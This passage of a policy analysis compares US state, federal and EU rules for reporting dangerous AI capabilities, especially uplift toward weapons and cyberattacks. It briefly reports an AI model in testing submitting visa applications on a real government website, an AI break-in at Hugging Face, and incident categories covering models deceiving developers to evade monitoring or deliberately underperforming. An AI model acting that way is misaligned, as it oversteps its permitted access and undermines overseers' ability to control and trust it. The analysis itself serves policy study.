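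Leaving out the actor makes some sense, as it does in OpenAI's cyber thresholds, but leaving out the baseline has a larger effect. A developer could not avoid reporting by showing that a rival's model, or even one that anyone can download, is equally capable. GPT-6 Astra, which developed a working attack on a widely used browser, would almost certainly qualify, and most of this year's leading models might too.

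If nearly every new model triggers a report, Commerce learns very little from receiving one. It would have to read the details to find out whether the latest model is more dangerous than the last. The clause also applies to capabilities that developers advertise. For example, a model that can help a maker of industrial software find flaws in its products can also help an attacker find them.

### When the seven days begin

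The reporting deadline runs from when a developer "knows, or reasonably believes", that reportable activity "has occurred". This wording suits a theft, which happens at a particular time, but is harder to apply to a capability. A capability emerges during training, usually without anyone noticing, and the evidence for it may build up over weeks of testing. The developer could "know" when the first surprising score comes in, when an analyst confirms it, or when a committee decides what it means.

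OpenAI's experience with Astra shows how much the start date of the seven-day period could matter. OpenAI concluded on 6 August that it could not rule out a Critical cyber rating, and it confirmed the rating on 1 September. The deadline would have been 13 August, three weeks before release, if counted from the first date, and 8 September, five days after release, if counted from the second. The bill's cyber clause is looser than OpenAI's Critical threshold, so the seven days might well have started before either date. OpenAI published its concern promptly, but a company that wanted to delay could argue that being unable to rule something out is different from believing it.

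Test results appear to trigger the bill's duty to report, because the clause on evading human control excludes some behaviour that appears only in tests designed to provoke it, while the weapons and cyber clauses have no such exclusion. But like the 2024 rule, the bill doesn't require any testing, and it doesn't cover what a developer should have known but didn't. The companies that test most carefully would therefore probably report most often and look the most dangerous. The Commerce Department could demand records to check compliance, but these would show only the tests that a company had chosen to run.

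### What the report contains and who sees it

As far as the developer knows these things, each report must include:

- a description of the incident, behaviour or capability;
- when the developer discovered it;
- any known or suspected attacker, weakness, failed safeguard or other cause;
- any known or reasonably suspected consequences for national security or public safety;
- anything else that Commerce requires.

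This form suits security breaches but is poor for reporting uplift. It doesn't require developers to report who the test participants were, what the comparison group had instead of the model, how many participants succeeded, or whether the safeguards were on. A developer could arguably meet the requirement to describe the capability by writing that its model "may provide some uplift to novices". Commerce could request these details under the last item, and most of them are already in the *STREAM* checklist.

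Developers could file before they had all the facts but would have to supplement their reports as they learned more. If there was an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm, Commerce would have to require faster reporting and inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs within 48 hours of receiving the report. An uplift finding about an unreleased model would probably not count as such a risk, because nobody outside the company can use it yet.

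For less urgent reports, Commerce would have 30 days to inform the same ten people. But the provision setting that deadline appears to refer to the paragraph on supplemental reports, so if it is read literally, Congress might never hear about an ordinary first report that had no supplement. This is presumably a mistake, and it would be easy to fix.

The maximum penalty would be $2 million per violation, and each day of a continuing violation would count separately, so a report 30 days late could cost up to $60 million. Commerce would have to consider the developer's good faith and degree of blame. It could also issue subpoenas and ask the Attorney General to go to court. The bill would keep the reports from public release and limit their use against the company that files them.

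### An invented finding under the bill

Suppose the Commerce Department has designated a developer's unreleased model. The developer recruits three groups of 100 novices and asks them to attempt a harmless task that stands in for one step of making a biological weapon. Ten people succeed with internet search, 30 with the best model already on the market, and 33 with the new model. The results arrive on 1 June. On 22 June, a company committee concludes that the uplift is material, and the model goes on sale on 24 June.

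| Question | Case for reporting | Case against reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Is the help material? | 23 more people in 100 succeed than with search | Only 3 more in 100 succeed than with the rival's model |
| Would the actors otherwise lack the ability? | 90 in 100 fail with search | Anyone can already use the rival's model |
| Could it pose serious risks? | The task represents a step towards a weapon | It is one step, and the stand-in may be easier than the real thing |
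| When is the report due? | 8 June, a week after the results | 29 June, a week after the committee's decision |

How the notification duty applies depends mostly on the choice of baseline. The gain over search is large and very unlikely to be due to chance. The 95% interval for the difference between the new model and the rival's runs from about −10 to +16 percentage points, so the new model may be no more helpful than the rival's. A company lawyer could defend either baseline in good faith, and under the later deadline the government might not learn of the result until the model had been on sale for five days.

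If the task had instead been to break into a simulated industrial network, with exactly the same numbers, the developer would very probably have to report, because the cyber clause does not accept the rival's model as an excuse. There seems to be little reason why the same evidence should be reportable for a cyberattack but perhaps not for a biological weapon, which could do more harm.

The near-miss clause could apply after release, for example when a user gets past the safeguards and obtains a workable plan for a weapon but fails only for lack of skill. The clause covers harm that was "reasonably likely to occur" but was prevented without any help from the developer's own safeguards, such as by the user's lack of capability. But if the user was never able to carry out the plan, it is doubtful that harm was reasonably likely, so Commerce would have to explain how both can be true. Clarifying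 this would be worth the effort, because these reports would show how close real people get to causing harm with a model's help, which a trial with volunteers cannot.

Commerce could fix many of these problems through regulation. The bill requires Commerce's regulations to "clearly describe" the information that developers must report, and those regulations could specify a baseline and when a test result counts as knowledge. A duty to run the tests would be a much bigger addition, and Congress would probably have to write it into the bill.

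### Support, status and other proposals

Rep. Nathaniel Moran told Reuters that the bill was an early-warning mechanism, PYMNTS reports. His office's *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act* includes endorsements from two advocacy groups, the Alliance for Secure AI and the AI Policy Network. Mark Beall, the network's president, argues that the government needs a "reliable window" into dangerous capabilities and that the bill would provide one "without dictating how companies innovate".

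The bill's main attraction is that a company would not need permission to train or release anything, and writing a report costs little compared with training a model. The obvious objection is that the bill is vague. With fines of up to $2 million a day, a cautious developer might report every model, while a less scrupulous one could use the ambiguities described above to report almost nothing. Supporters can reply that detailed definitions would soon go out of date and that regulations are easier to change than laws. Both points are reasonable, but Commerce would still have to decide what uplift means, which is the hardest part.

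The bill has made little visible progress. Moran introduced it without cosponsors, and the U.S. House of Representatives referred it to the Committee on Energy and Commerce the same day. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

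In July, Moran and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced a stronger bill. According to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), developers of the most powerful systems would have to be able to slow them down or shut them off, and the Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so. Companies would also have to report certain incidents to Homeland Security and preserve records, including model weights, for investigators. If both bills passed, a developer might have to report the same event to two departments, only one of which could order a shutdown.

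Other proposals rely on voluntary reports. A bill from Deborah Ross, Jeff Hurd and Don Beyer would create a federal programme through which developers could disclose vulnerabilities in their models, according to the Office of Rep. Deborah Ross. A prompt that defeats a model's safeguards would seem to count as a vulnerability, but a finding that the model greatly helps novices probably would not, because the model may be working as its developer intended. Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) had earlier proposed a voluntary national hub for incident reports in *Message Incoming*. They open by asking whether a laboratory that discovered a new dangerous capability would tell the world, tell the government in confidence, or quietly fix the problem before release.

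Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, designed a fuller early-warning system in 2024. Developers and outside researchers would send evidence of dangerous capabilities to a central coordinator, through voluntary or mandatory channels, and the coordinator would pass important reports to the agencies and companies best placed to respond. Moran's bill would let Commerce share reports with other agencies, but the only response it would require is informing Congress.

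The current administration is building its own channel for incident reports. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model in testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a real State Department website after a practice version failed to load. The company had itself reported the incident to the government. The White House task force then announced that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing the reporting process, according to Hoefer.

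### The cryptography disclosures

Developers have already told the government about dangerous capabilities without a law like Moran's. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies say that they "promptly reported" the weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely on what to make public and when. They have restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods. They also say that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat and don't affect the newer federal standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers.

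The government acted on the companies' warning before any attacker was known to have found the same weaknesses. On 2 December, the NSA (2026), the US agency responsible for making and breaking codes, advised operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, list where they rely on older methods, and prioritize equipment that is hard to update later.

VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been privately telling the NSA and Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation about unexpectedly fast progress since the summer. The companies had not broken the encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. According to VandeHei, the administration asked them to pause this work, partly for fear that China would steal it. Barrett (2026),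 in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, reports that the NSA disputes reports that it asked for a pause. VandeHei also writes that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models", and compares the NSA's role to "a secret regulatory regime".

Anthropic publishes some findings of this kind. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described attacks on a proposed digital signature scheme and on a weakened version of a common cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. The company seems to publish when real systems are safe and to notify the government first when they are not. This is sensible, but the company itself decides whether a finding puts real systems at risk.

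Moran's bill would probably have covered the December findings if Commerce had designated the unreleased models. Its cyber clause includes the discovery of vulnerabilities in widely used digital infrastructure, and cryptography is part of that infrastructure. The companies would have had to report within seven days and give the date of discovery. In their statement, they decline to publish exact timelines, so outsiders can't tell how soon "promptly" was. The bill wouldn't have made the dates public, but Commerce would have had them and could have fined a company that reported late.

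This case does not show that voluntary notice is enough, because nobody can count the findings that other companies kept to themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI also had a strong interest in a quick response, because they depend on the same cryptography and are now hurrying to replace it in their own systems by mid-2027. A developer gains much less by reporting that its new model helps novices with a biological weapon, particularly if it expects the government to ask for a delay.

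The government would also find it harder to respond to a report like that. The cryptographic weaknesses had a known remedy, since post-quantum standards already existed and the NSA could tell people to adopt them. Biology has no equivalent remedy. Officials could warn the companies that sell laboratory materials, but otherwise they would mostly have to ask the developer for stronger safeguards or a later release. Moran's bill would not give Commerce the power to order either.

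## Duties to publish risk assessments when a model is released

The state laws already enacted mostly require a report when a developer releases a model, whereas Moran's bill would require one when a developer discovers something dangerous. California, New York and Illinois make the largest developers publish summaries of their risk assessments with each new frontier model, and the FRONTIER Act would make this a national rule. None of these disclosure rules sets a figure for uplift or specifies how to measure it.

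### Who has to publish under SB 53

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), better known as SB 53, covers frontier developers, defined as anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computational operations, including later fine-tuning. The Biden administration's 2024 proposal used the same figure. Only large frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, have to publish anything about their risk assessments.

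When a smaller frontier developer releases a new model, it has to publish only basic facts, such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. It must also report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the penalty clause names only large frontier developers. A startup could therefore spend a billion dollars of investors' money on a frontier model and publish no risk assessment until its sales were high enough to make it a large frontier developer.

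### The framework and the release report

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework, comply with it, and review it every year. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer sets thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, how it assesses models against those thresholds, and how it uses outside assessors. The developer chooses the thresholds and tests.

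Because developers must comply with their own frameworks, a voluntary promise becomes a legal duty. This gives companies a reason to promise less. For example, a developer that promises to run a trial with 200 novices before every major release could owe up to $1 million if it skips one, while a developer that promises only a multiple-choice test can legally release models for years without running any trials with people. Companies can also weaken a framework later, as long as they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

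A large developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report must summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk under its framework, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps the company took to follow the framework. A model card can serve as the report, so companies that already published model cards could continue much as before.

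The word "summaries" gives the company a lot of discretion. Suppose again that 10 novices in 100 complete a weapons-related task with internet search, 30 with a rival's model and 33 with the new model. The developer could summarise this as a threefold increase over search, a 10% improvement on the rival, or no material uplift beyond existing tools. SB 53 doesn't require it to give the baseline, the number of participants, or whether the safeguards were on. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts those that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A company could probably defend any of the three summaries on that basis. Under SB 53, developers are "encouraged, but not required" to go further and follow industry best practice, such as the *STREAM* checklist.

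### Summaries for the state

Because a company can use a model internally long before selling it, California requires large developers that assess the catastrophic risks of such use to send summaries of their findings to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. They are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law.

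A developer probably would not have to include a finding about novices in one of these summaries. The framework clause on internal use mentions models that get around oversight, which is a danger even if no outsider uses the model. A novice uplift trial is about outsiders, who can't use the model until its release. A developer could reasonably argue that such a trial assesses the risk of selling the model and belongs in the release report. The duty also covers only existing assessments, so a company that made none would have nothing to summarise.

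### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature repealed the first version of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and replaced it with a text that closely follows SB 53. The amended act has the same computing and revenue thresholds and the same definition of catastrophic risk, and it requires nearly the same report when a model is released. It applies to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York.

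Some of the changes make minimal compliance harder. The framework must describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject, whereas California requires only a description of how the company approaches it. A developer can change the schedule for its internal-use summaries only if the state agrees. Incident reports are due within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will receive the reports and can share them, along with the internal-use summaries, with other government bodies. Large developers will have to register their ownership with this office and pay its costs, and repeat violations can cost $3 million each.

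Illinois followed in July, when Governor JB Pritzker signed a similar act (WGLT, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as New York's, but its duties on frameworks and audits begin a year later, according to a guide by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The firm considers the three states' laws to be in effect a national standard, because developers of the most advanced models will operate in all three states.

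The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as passed by the state senate, requires summaries of risk assessments in a machine-readable format, "to facilitate verification of model claims". This would make it easier to collect results from many companies, but it would not make them comparable, because each company would still choose its own tests.

The larger difference is Illinois's yearly audit, which neither California nor New York requires. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that SB 53 provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. An Illinois auditor will be able to see unredacted documents and will report whether the company substantially complied. The auditor should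 notice if a developer promised a trial with novices and never ran it. But the auditor doesn't have to judge the quality of the framework, so a company that promised only weak tests could pass every year.

### Section 4 of the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act is a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Section 4 of the July text takes most of its reporting rules from the state laws and puts the Commerce Department in charge. The computing threshold is again 10²⁶ operations, but the bill defines large developers differently. Over the previous three years, the company and its affiliates must have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Companies in a higher tier, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, would also have to hire licensed outside verifiers.

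The spending test would catch well-funded startups that SB 53 misses. For example, a company that had spent $2 billion and earned $100 million over three years would be a large developer under the bill but not under SB 53. The reverse would be true of a company that earned $600 million a year and had spent $900 million on AI over three years. The first company seems more likely to have a dangerous model, so the bill's test is probably better.

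The Commerce Department could raise these thresholds but not lower them, so Congress would have to change the law if developers learned to train dangerous models with less computing power. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to that state's definitions every year from January 2027, and its recommendations can include lower thresholds.

The bill would require a developer to publish, by the time of release, information about "each assessment" of catastrophic risk that it made under its framework, and the results of each. This sounds stricter than California's requirement for summaries, because a company that ran five tests and got one alarming result would have to report on all five. However, the bill's next paragraph calls these disclosures "summaries", so a developer could argue that a sentence on each is enough. As written, the duty applies to every frontier developer,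 but only large ones must have a framework, so a smaller company might have no assessments that count.

An exception covers models released under confidentiality obligations for reasons of security or national security. The developer could delay publishing the report until a wider release, provided that Commerce had it by the time of the confidential release.

Section 3 may contain the most important provision for uplift. It would give Commerce 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks, including how companies identify their risk thresholds. Commerce could use this power to require every framework to specify an actor, a task and a baseline, and companies would then have to publish assessments based on those specifications. The bill does not require Commerce to do this, and a department that preferred to regulate lightly could repeat the wording of the statute.

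Large developers would also have to send Commerce a summary of the risks from internal use at least every three months, unless Commerce agreed to a different schedule. The penalty for breaking section 4 would be up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Illinois act | FRONTIER Act (July text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Takes effect 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 2028 | Bill in the House |
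| Large developer | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | Same | Same | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Risk assessments at release | Summaries | Summaries | Machine-readable summaries | Information on each assessment and its results, machine-readable |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly compliance audit | No | No | Yes | Yes |
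| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million per violation per day |

### Why a dangerous capability is not an incident

All four texts require developers to report critical safety incidents to the government, and much faster than they must report anything else about risk. The FRONTIER Act lists four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, including changing or stealing them;
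- harm that results when a catastrophic risk materialises;
- loss of control of a model;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

The state lists are narrower because they include theft of the weights or loss of control only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. No list includes the discovery that a model can help people make a weapon. The closest item is harm from a catastrophic risk, which would be reported too late to prevent that harm.

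This omission is odd because the California legislature's findings justified incident reports partly as a way for the government to respond "in the event that advanced capabilities emerge" that may threaten the public. But a capability can emerge in a test without causing any of the listed incidents.

In the invented example, Moran's bill would require a report by 8 or 29 June, depending on when the seven days begin. Under SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act, the developer would have until the model's release on 24 June to publish its assessment, and the government would normally read it at the same time as everyone else. If the developer decided that the model was too dangerous to sell, it would never have to publish a release report, so the government would be least informed about the models that most worried developers. The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December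 came from unreleased models, so a duty to publish at release would not have covered them either.

The July text of the FRONTIER Act would allow earlier warnings by requiring Commerce to set up a confidential channel for large developers to report catastrophic risk from any of their models. But section 4 requires developers to use the channel only for their summaries on internal use. One more sentence in the bill could require them to report uplift findings through it as well, by a deadline.

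California also bars developers from punishing staff responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents for telling the attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. An employee who had seen an alarming trial result could use this protection before the model's release, but would need reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities posed the danger. That might be hard to show for a model that had not left the company. Illinois has similar protections, but New York's act has none, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

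### Expert-level help and help that is not publicly available

Developers must publish assessments of catastrophic risk, so the definition of that term affects what they have to measure. SB 53's definition includes a model "providing expert-level assistance in the creation or release" of a CBRN weapon, and the New York and Illinois texts use the same words. The FRONTIER Act's definition omits "expert-level", covers "assistance that is not publicly available", and adds cyber weapons.

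To decide whether a model's help is expert-level, a developer has to compare the model with a human specialist. Red-team ratings and tests with expert baselines both do this, but their results can conflict. Claude Mythos 5.1 far outscored the average expert on the virology test, but the biologists who worked with it gave its help a median rating below the level of a knowledgeable specialist. SB 53 doesn't define "expert-level", so Anthropic could defend either answer for biology.

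A human trial could test more directly whether a model's help is close to expert-level by giving one group an expert to consult. Neither the Active Site trial nor the study by Zhang and colleagues had such a group. In the invented trial, 33 novices in 100 succeeded with the new model, 23 more than with internet search. The model's help is close to expert-level if 35 in 100 would have succeeded with a human expert advising them, but far below that if 90 would have. The uplift over internet search is the same in either case.

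"Expert-level" therefore describes the quality of the help, not how much difference it makes. A model could qualify by giving excellent advice to someone who doesn't need it. A developer could also argue that patient but ordinary advice doesn't qualify, even if it triples novices' success rate.

The FRONTIER Act's wording leads to a different measurement, because the developer has to find out what people could do with public sources and then what the model adds, as in a trial with a control group. Even basic help counts if nobody could get it elsewhere. In the invented trial, the new model adds 3 people in 100 if a rival's chatbot counts as publicly available, and 23 if it doesn't.

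Another part of the definition, an exclusion that also appears in all three state laws, gives some guidance. A risk does not count if the model only repeats information that people can already find in much the same form "from a source other than a foundation model". This excludes information found in a textbook but not information that only chatbots provide. If assistance counted as "publicly available" because a rival's chatbot already provided it, the words "other than a foundation model" would have little effect in weapons cases. This suggests that the FRONTIER Act should be read as covering total uplift. But a company's lawyers could reply that Congress knew how to exclude foundation models and chose not to in the clause on assistance.

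The exclusion also covers only "information". A chatbot that explains from a photograph why an experiment failed may use only published facts, but its explanation is new. A developer that checked whether each fact was online would miss this kind of help.

| Kind of help | SB 53, New York and Illinois | FRONTIER Act (July text) |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-level help with a biological weapon, available nowhere else | Counts | Counts |
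| The same help, when a rival's chatbot also gives it | Counts | Unclear |
| Basic help with a biological weapon, available nowhere else | Probably doesn't count | Counts |
| Information also printed in a public textbook | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |
| Help for a human hacker building a cyber weapon | Doesn't count as weapons help | Counts if not publicly available |

The state definitions cover almost no uplift for cyberattacks, because they count an attack only if the model carries it out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". They would exclude several of the worst break-ins that Anthropic investigated, in which a human directed every step. The large uplift in the penetration-testing trial by Yu and colleagues would also reveal little about the risk as the states define it. Tests of agents attacking a network alone would be more relevant. The FRONTIER Act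 keeps the clause on unsupervised attacks but adds a weapons clause that would make trials like Yu and colleagues' relevant too, although the Act doesn't define a cyber weapon.

Under all of these texts, help with a weapon meets the definition only if there is also a foreseeable and material risk of deaths, injuries or damage on a catastrophic scale. A developer could find that its model gives large uplift at one step of making a weapon and still conclude that the risk is too remote, because attackers would fail at another step. That conclusion depends on guesses about attackers, which developers are badly placed to make. A law could avoid this problem by requiring developers to publish the uplift result whatever they concluded about the risk.

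The definition includes risk from a model's "storage" as well as its use, probably because a stored model could be stolen. A thief would not be limited by the filters on the public product, so developers have a good reason to test models with their safeguards off as well as on, although none of the texts says so.

### The first year of SB 53

*Trust but Verify* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, November 2026) is a guide to putting SB 53, a California law signed in 2025, into practice. It describes the law mainly as a way to gather evidence for later policy. Governments that act early may lock in bad rules, while those that wait may leave people exposed. SB 53 therefore relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and gives public bodies some power to check their claims.

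The Carnegie report identifies quite basic design choices as important at this stage, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed frameworks should be, and how officials should sort information about incidents. It concludes that California still needs better ways to evaluate models and must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. SB 53 requires frameworks and release reports, but it has evidently not settled how much they should contain.

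The law's effect is hard to measure because the leading companies already published much of this material. The legislature acknowledged this in SB 53's findings, and complained only that not all developers reported consistently or sufficiently. The effect on reporting about uplift looks small so far. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, published almost a year after Newsom signed the law, contains detailed scores but no new trial with people, which SB 53 didn't require. The law may make more difference at companies that would otherwise have published nothing, or in future, if a developer wants to stop publishing and the law prevents it.

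From 1 January 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly report with anonymised information about critical safety incidents, and its attorney general must publish one about whistleblowers. Neither report has to cover the assessments of internal use. The public will still have to look for uplift results in the companies' own documents.

SB 53's best-known gap is in the incidents it covers. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law did not cover OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote it, considers this a mistake. The law covers a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, which helps explain the gap. The FRONTIER Act has no such requirement, so it would probably have covered the break-in.

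Supporters of SB 53 can fairly argue that it was never meant to do everything. AEI calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. The libertarian Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* also praises the law but argues that its real test will be the value of the information it produces. By that standard, there is a strong case for requiring at least a baseline and a sample size, because without them readers often cannot tell what an uplift claim means. These requirements would not dictate which models developers build or when they release them.

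### Changes under way

California may soon make some of these choices for companies. In *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a press release of 18 November, the governor's office recommended that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and release. It also recommended wider incident reporting and the power to order an emergency shutdown. The summary of the recommendations doesn't mention uplift, but state standards for safety testing would be an obvious place to define it.

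Newsom has signed two laws that could support such a system. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess models for safety, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence.

On 7 December, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which would strengthen SB 53. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, strongly endorses AB 1 once its technical problems are fixed, and thinks it would bring SB 53 closer to what it should have been. A more aggressive bill, SB 27, is more about the pace of development than disclosure. It would limit the computing power that companies can devote to AI research and could eventually cap how capable their models become.

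Other states are considering their own laws. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks. It lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts alongside the three enacted laws. But the definitions of which developers are covered are starting to diverge. According to the Reason Foundation, Michigan's bill has no computing threshold and would cover any company that spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model. The foundation worries that a dozen such laws would each require a different compliance plan.

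Congress could override the states before many of these duties begin. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a discussion draft by Obernolte and Trahan, the Great American AI Act, that would create a federal framework and block state laws on AI model development for three years. Nobody has formally introduced the draft. Federal duties might also take time to begin, since the July text of the FRONTIER Act gives large developers a year after enactment to publish their first frameworks. If Congress blocked the state laws immediately but started its own duties a year later, developers could release models during that year with no legal duty to publish a risk assessment.

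## Model reports to the EU AI Office and the proposal for a standard uplift format

Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of the most advanced models answer to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. Developers that sign a voluntary Code of Practice agree to send the office a detailed report on each model. These reports must contain much more than the American laws require, but developers choose their own tests, so a report doesn't have to include any measurement of uplift.

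### Who is covered

The Act regulates general-purpose AI models. The Commission's guidelines define these as models that can generate language and were trained with more than 10²³ computational operations, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. The Act imposes stricter duties on general-purpose models "with systemic risk", and presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American laws. It sets no minimum revenue, so a startup with no sales can be covered.

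The Code's longest chapter, available as Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, comes with a statement from the independent experts who led the drafting. They assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow the chapter, but warned that hundreds of models could exceed 10²⁵ operations within a few years. They asked the Commission to update the threshold and give developers a quick way to contest the presumption.

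CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, says Article 55 of the Act requires these companies to evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but companies have until 2 August 2027 to bring older models into compliance, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

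The Act does not explain in detail how to carry out these duties, so the Commission published the Code in July 2025. Companies that sign and follow the Code get what CSET calls a presumption of conformity, meaning that regulators will assume they comply with the Act. Companies that don't sign must still comply and show in some other way that they do. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* says the Commission also uses the Code to help judge these alternatives.

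### The risks and tests in the Code

Every signatory must assess four risks: CBRN attacks or accidents, large-scale cyberattacks, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. The CBRN risk includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" and significantly increasing the impact they could achieve. The first part describes uplift for people who could not otherwise make a weapon. The second also covers experts who could make one anyway but might make a more harmful one with a model's help. The cyber risk has the same two parts, so it includes help for human attackers, unlike the definitions in the American state laws.

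Neither definition specifies a baseline, so the comparison could be with the time before chatbots or before this model. The Code also doesn't define how large a change must be to count as significant.

Developers must run "at least state-of-the-art" evaluations of each risk. The chapter mentions uplift only in its list of possible methods, which includes "human uplift studies" alongside benchmarks, red-teaming and simulations. The methods are only examples, so a developer can leave uplift studies out. The Code leaves open whether written tests alone are state of the art for biology. The AI Office could argue that they aren't, because the Active Site trial showed how badly they can predict what novices do in a laboratory. The developer could reply that no company runs a large laboratory trial for each release.

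The Code is stricter about how developers run the tests they choose. Its appendix on evaluations requires scientific rigour, which developers can demonstrate through large enough samples, measurements of statistical power, and blinded grading. Testers must draw out at least as much of the model's capability as the relevant attackers could, and minimise the risk that it deliberately underperforms. Developers must give testers the resources to find refusals and software faults that lower the scores. Outside evaluators must usually test the model too.

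The Code gives at least 20 business days (four weeks) as an appropriate time for most evaluations. That is enough for benchmarks, red-teaming and short written exercises, but the laboratory work in the Active Site trial took eight weeks. A developer that allowed only 20 business days would not have time for a trial like that.

Developers compare the results with risk tiers, which are the Code's version of capability thresholds. The tiers for the four required risks must be measurable and based on what the model can do, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. CSET points out that companies decide how much risk to accept but must do so in advance, which makes it harder to relax the standard just before a release. Anthropic's main policy has no cyber threshold, so the company would need one in another document to follow the Code.

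Developers must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution. This could give the AI Office months of warning, which neither a model card nor a seven-day notice can provide. But a forecast of reaching "tier 3" next spring is only useful if tier 3 means something specific, such as doubling the share of novices who can complete a certain task.

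### What a model report must contain

A signatory has to produce a Safety and Security Model Report before it puts a model on the EU market. The most important contents for uplift are:

- a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, and the foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold;
- all evaluation results relevant to the risks, with an account of the tasks, the scoring and how testers got the best from the model;
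- how the scores compare with human baselines "where applicable", and between versions of the model and test settings;
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation;
- a comparison of the risks with safeguards in place and with the model's abilities fully drawn out;
- any available reports from outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows;
- how the developer plans to develop the model further over the next six months.

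In the hypothetical trial from the earlier sections, 10 novices in 100 succeeded with internet search, 30 with a rival's model and 33 with the new one. Under California's SB 53, the developer could choose whichever comparison suited it. Under the Code, it would have to file all relevant results and describe how it ran the trial, so the AI Office could make both comparisons.

But the Code doesn't require the developer to run such a trial or include those comparison groups. A "human baseline" can be how well experts do on the same test, which doesn't show how much the model helps a novice.

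Comparing estimates of risk with and without safeguards would fill a gap in current model cards, but the Code allows developers to express those estimates in words. One company might report that its safeguards reduce the risk from "critical" to "moderate", and another that they cut the yearly probability of an attack by two-thirds. The AI Office would have trouble telling which safeguards worked better.

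### When the report is due

The AI Office must receive the report by the time the model goes on the market, with nothing removed unless national security law requires it. Developers can file up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers them to be acting in good faith and they provide an interim report. The interim report must justify releasing the model and describe any major changes to the wider risks, but it doesn't have to include the full evaluation results. If the model in the invented example went on sale on 24 June, the trial results could reach the AI Office as late as 15 July.

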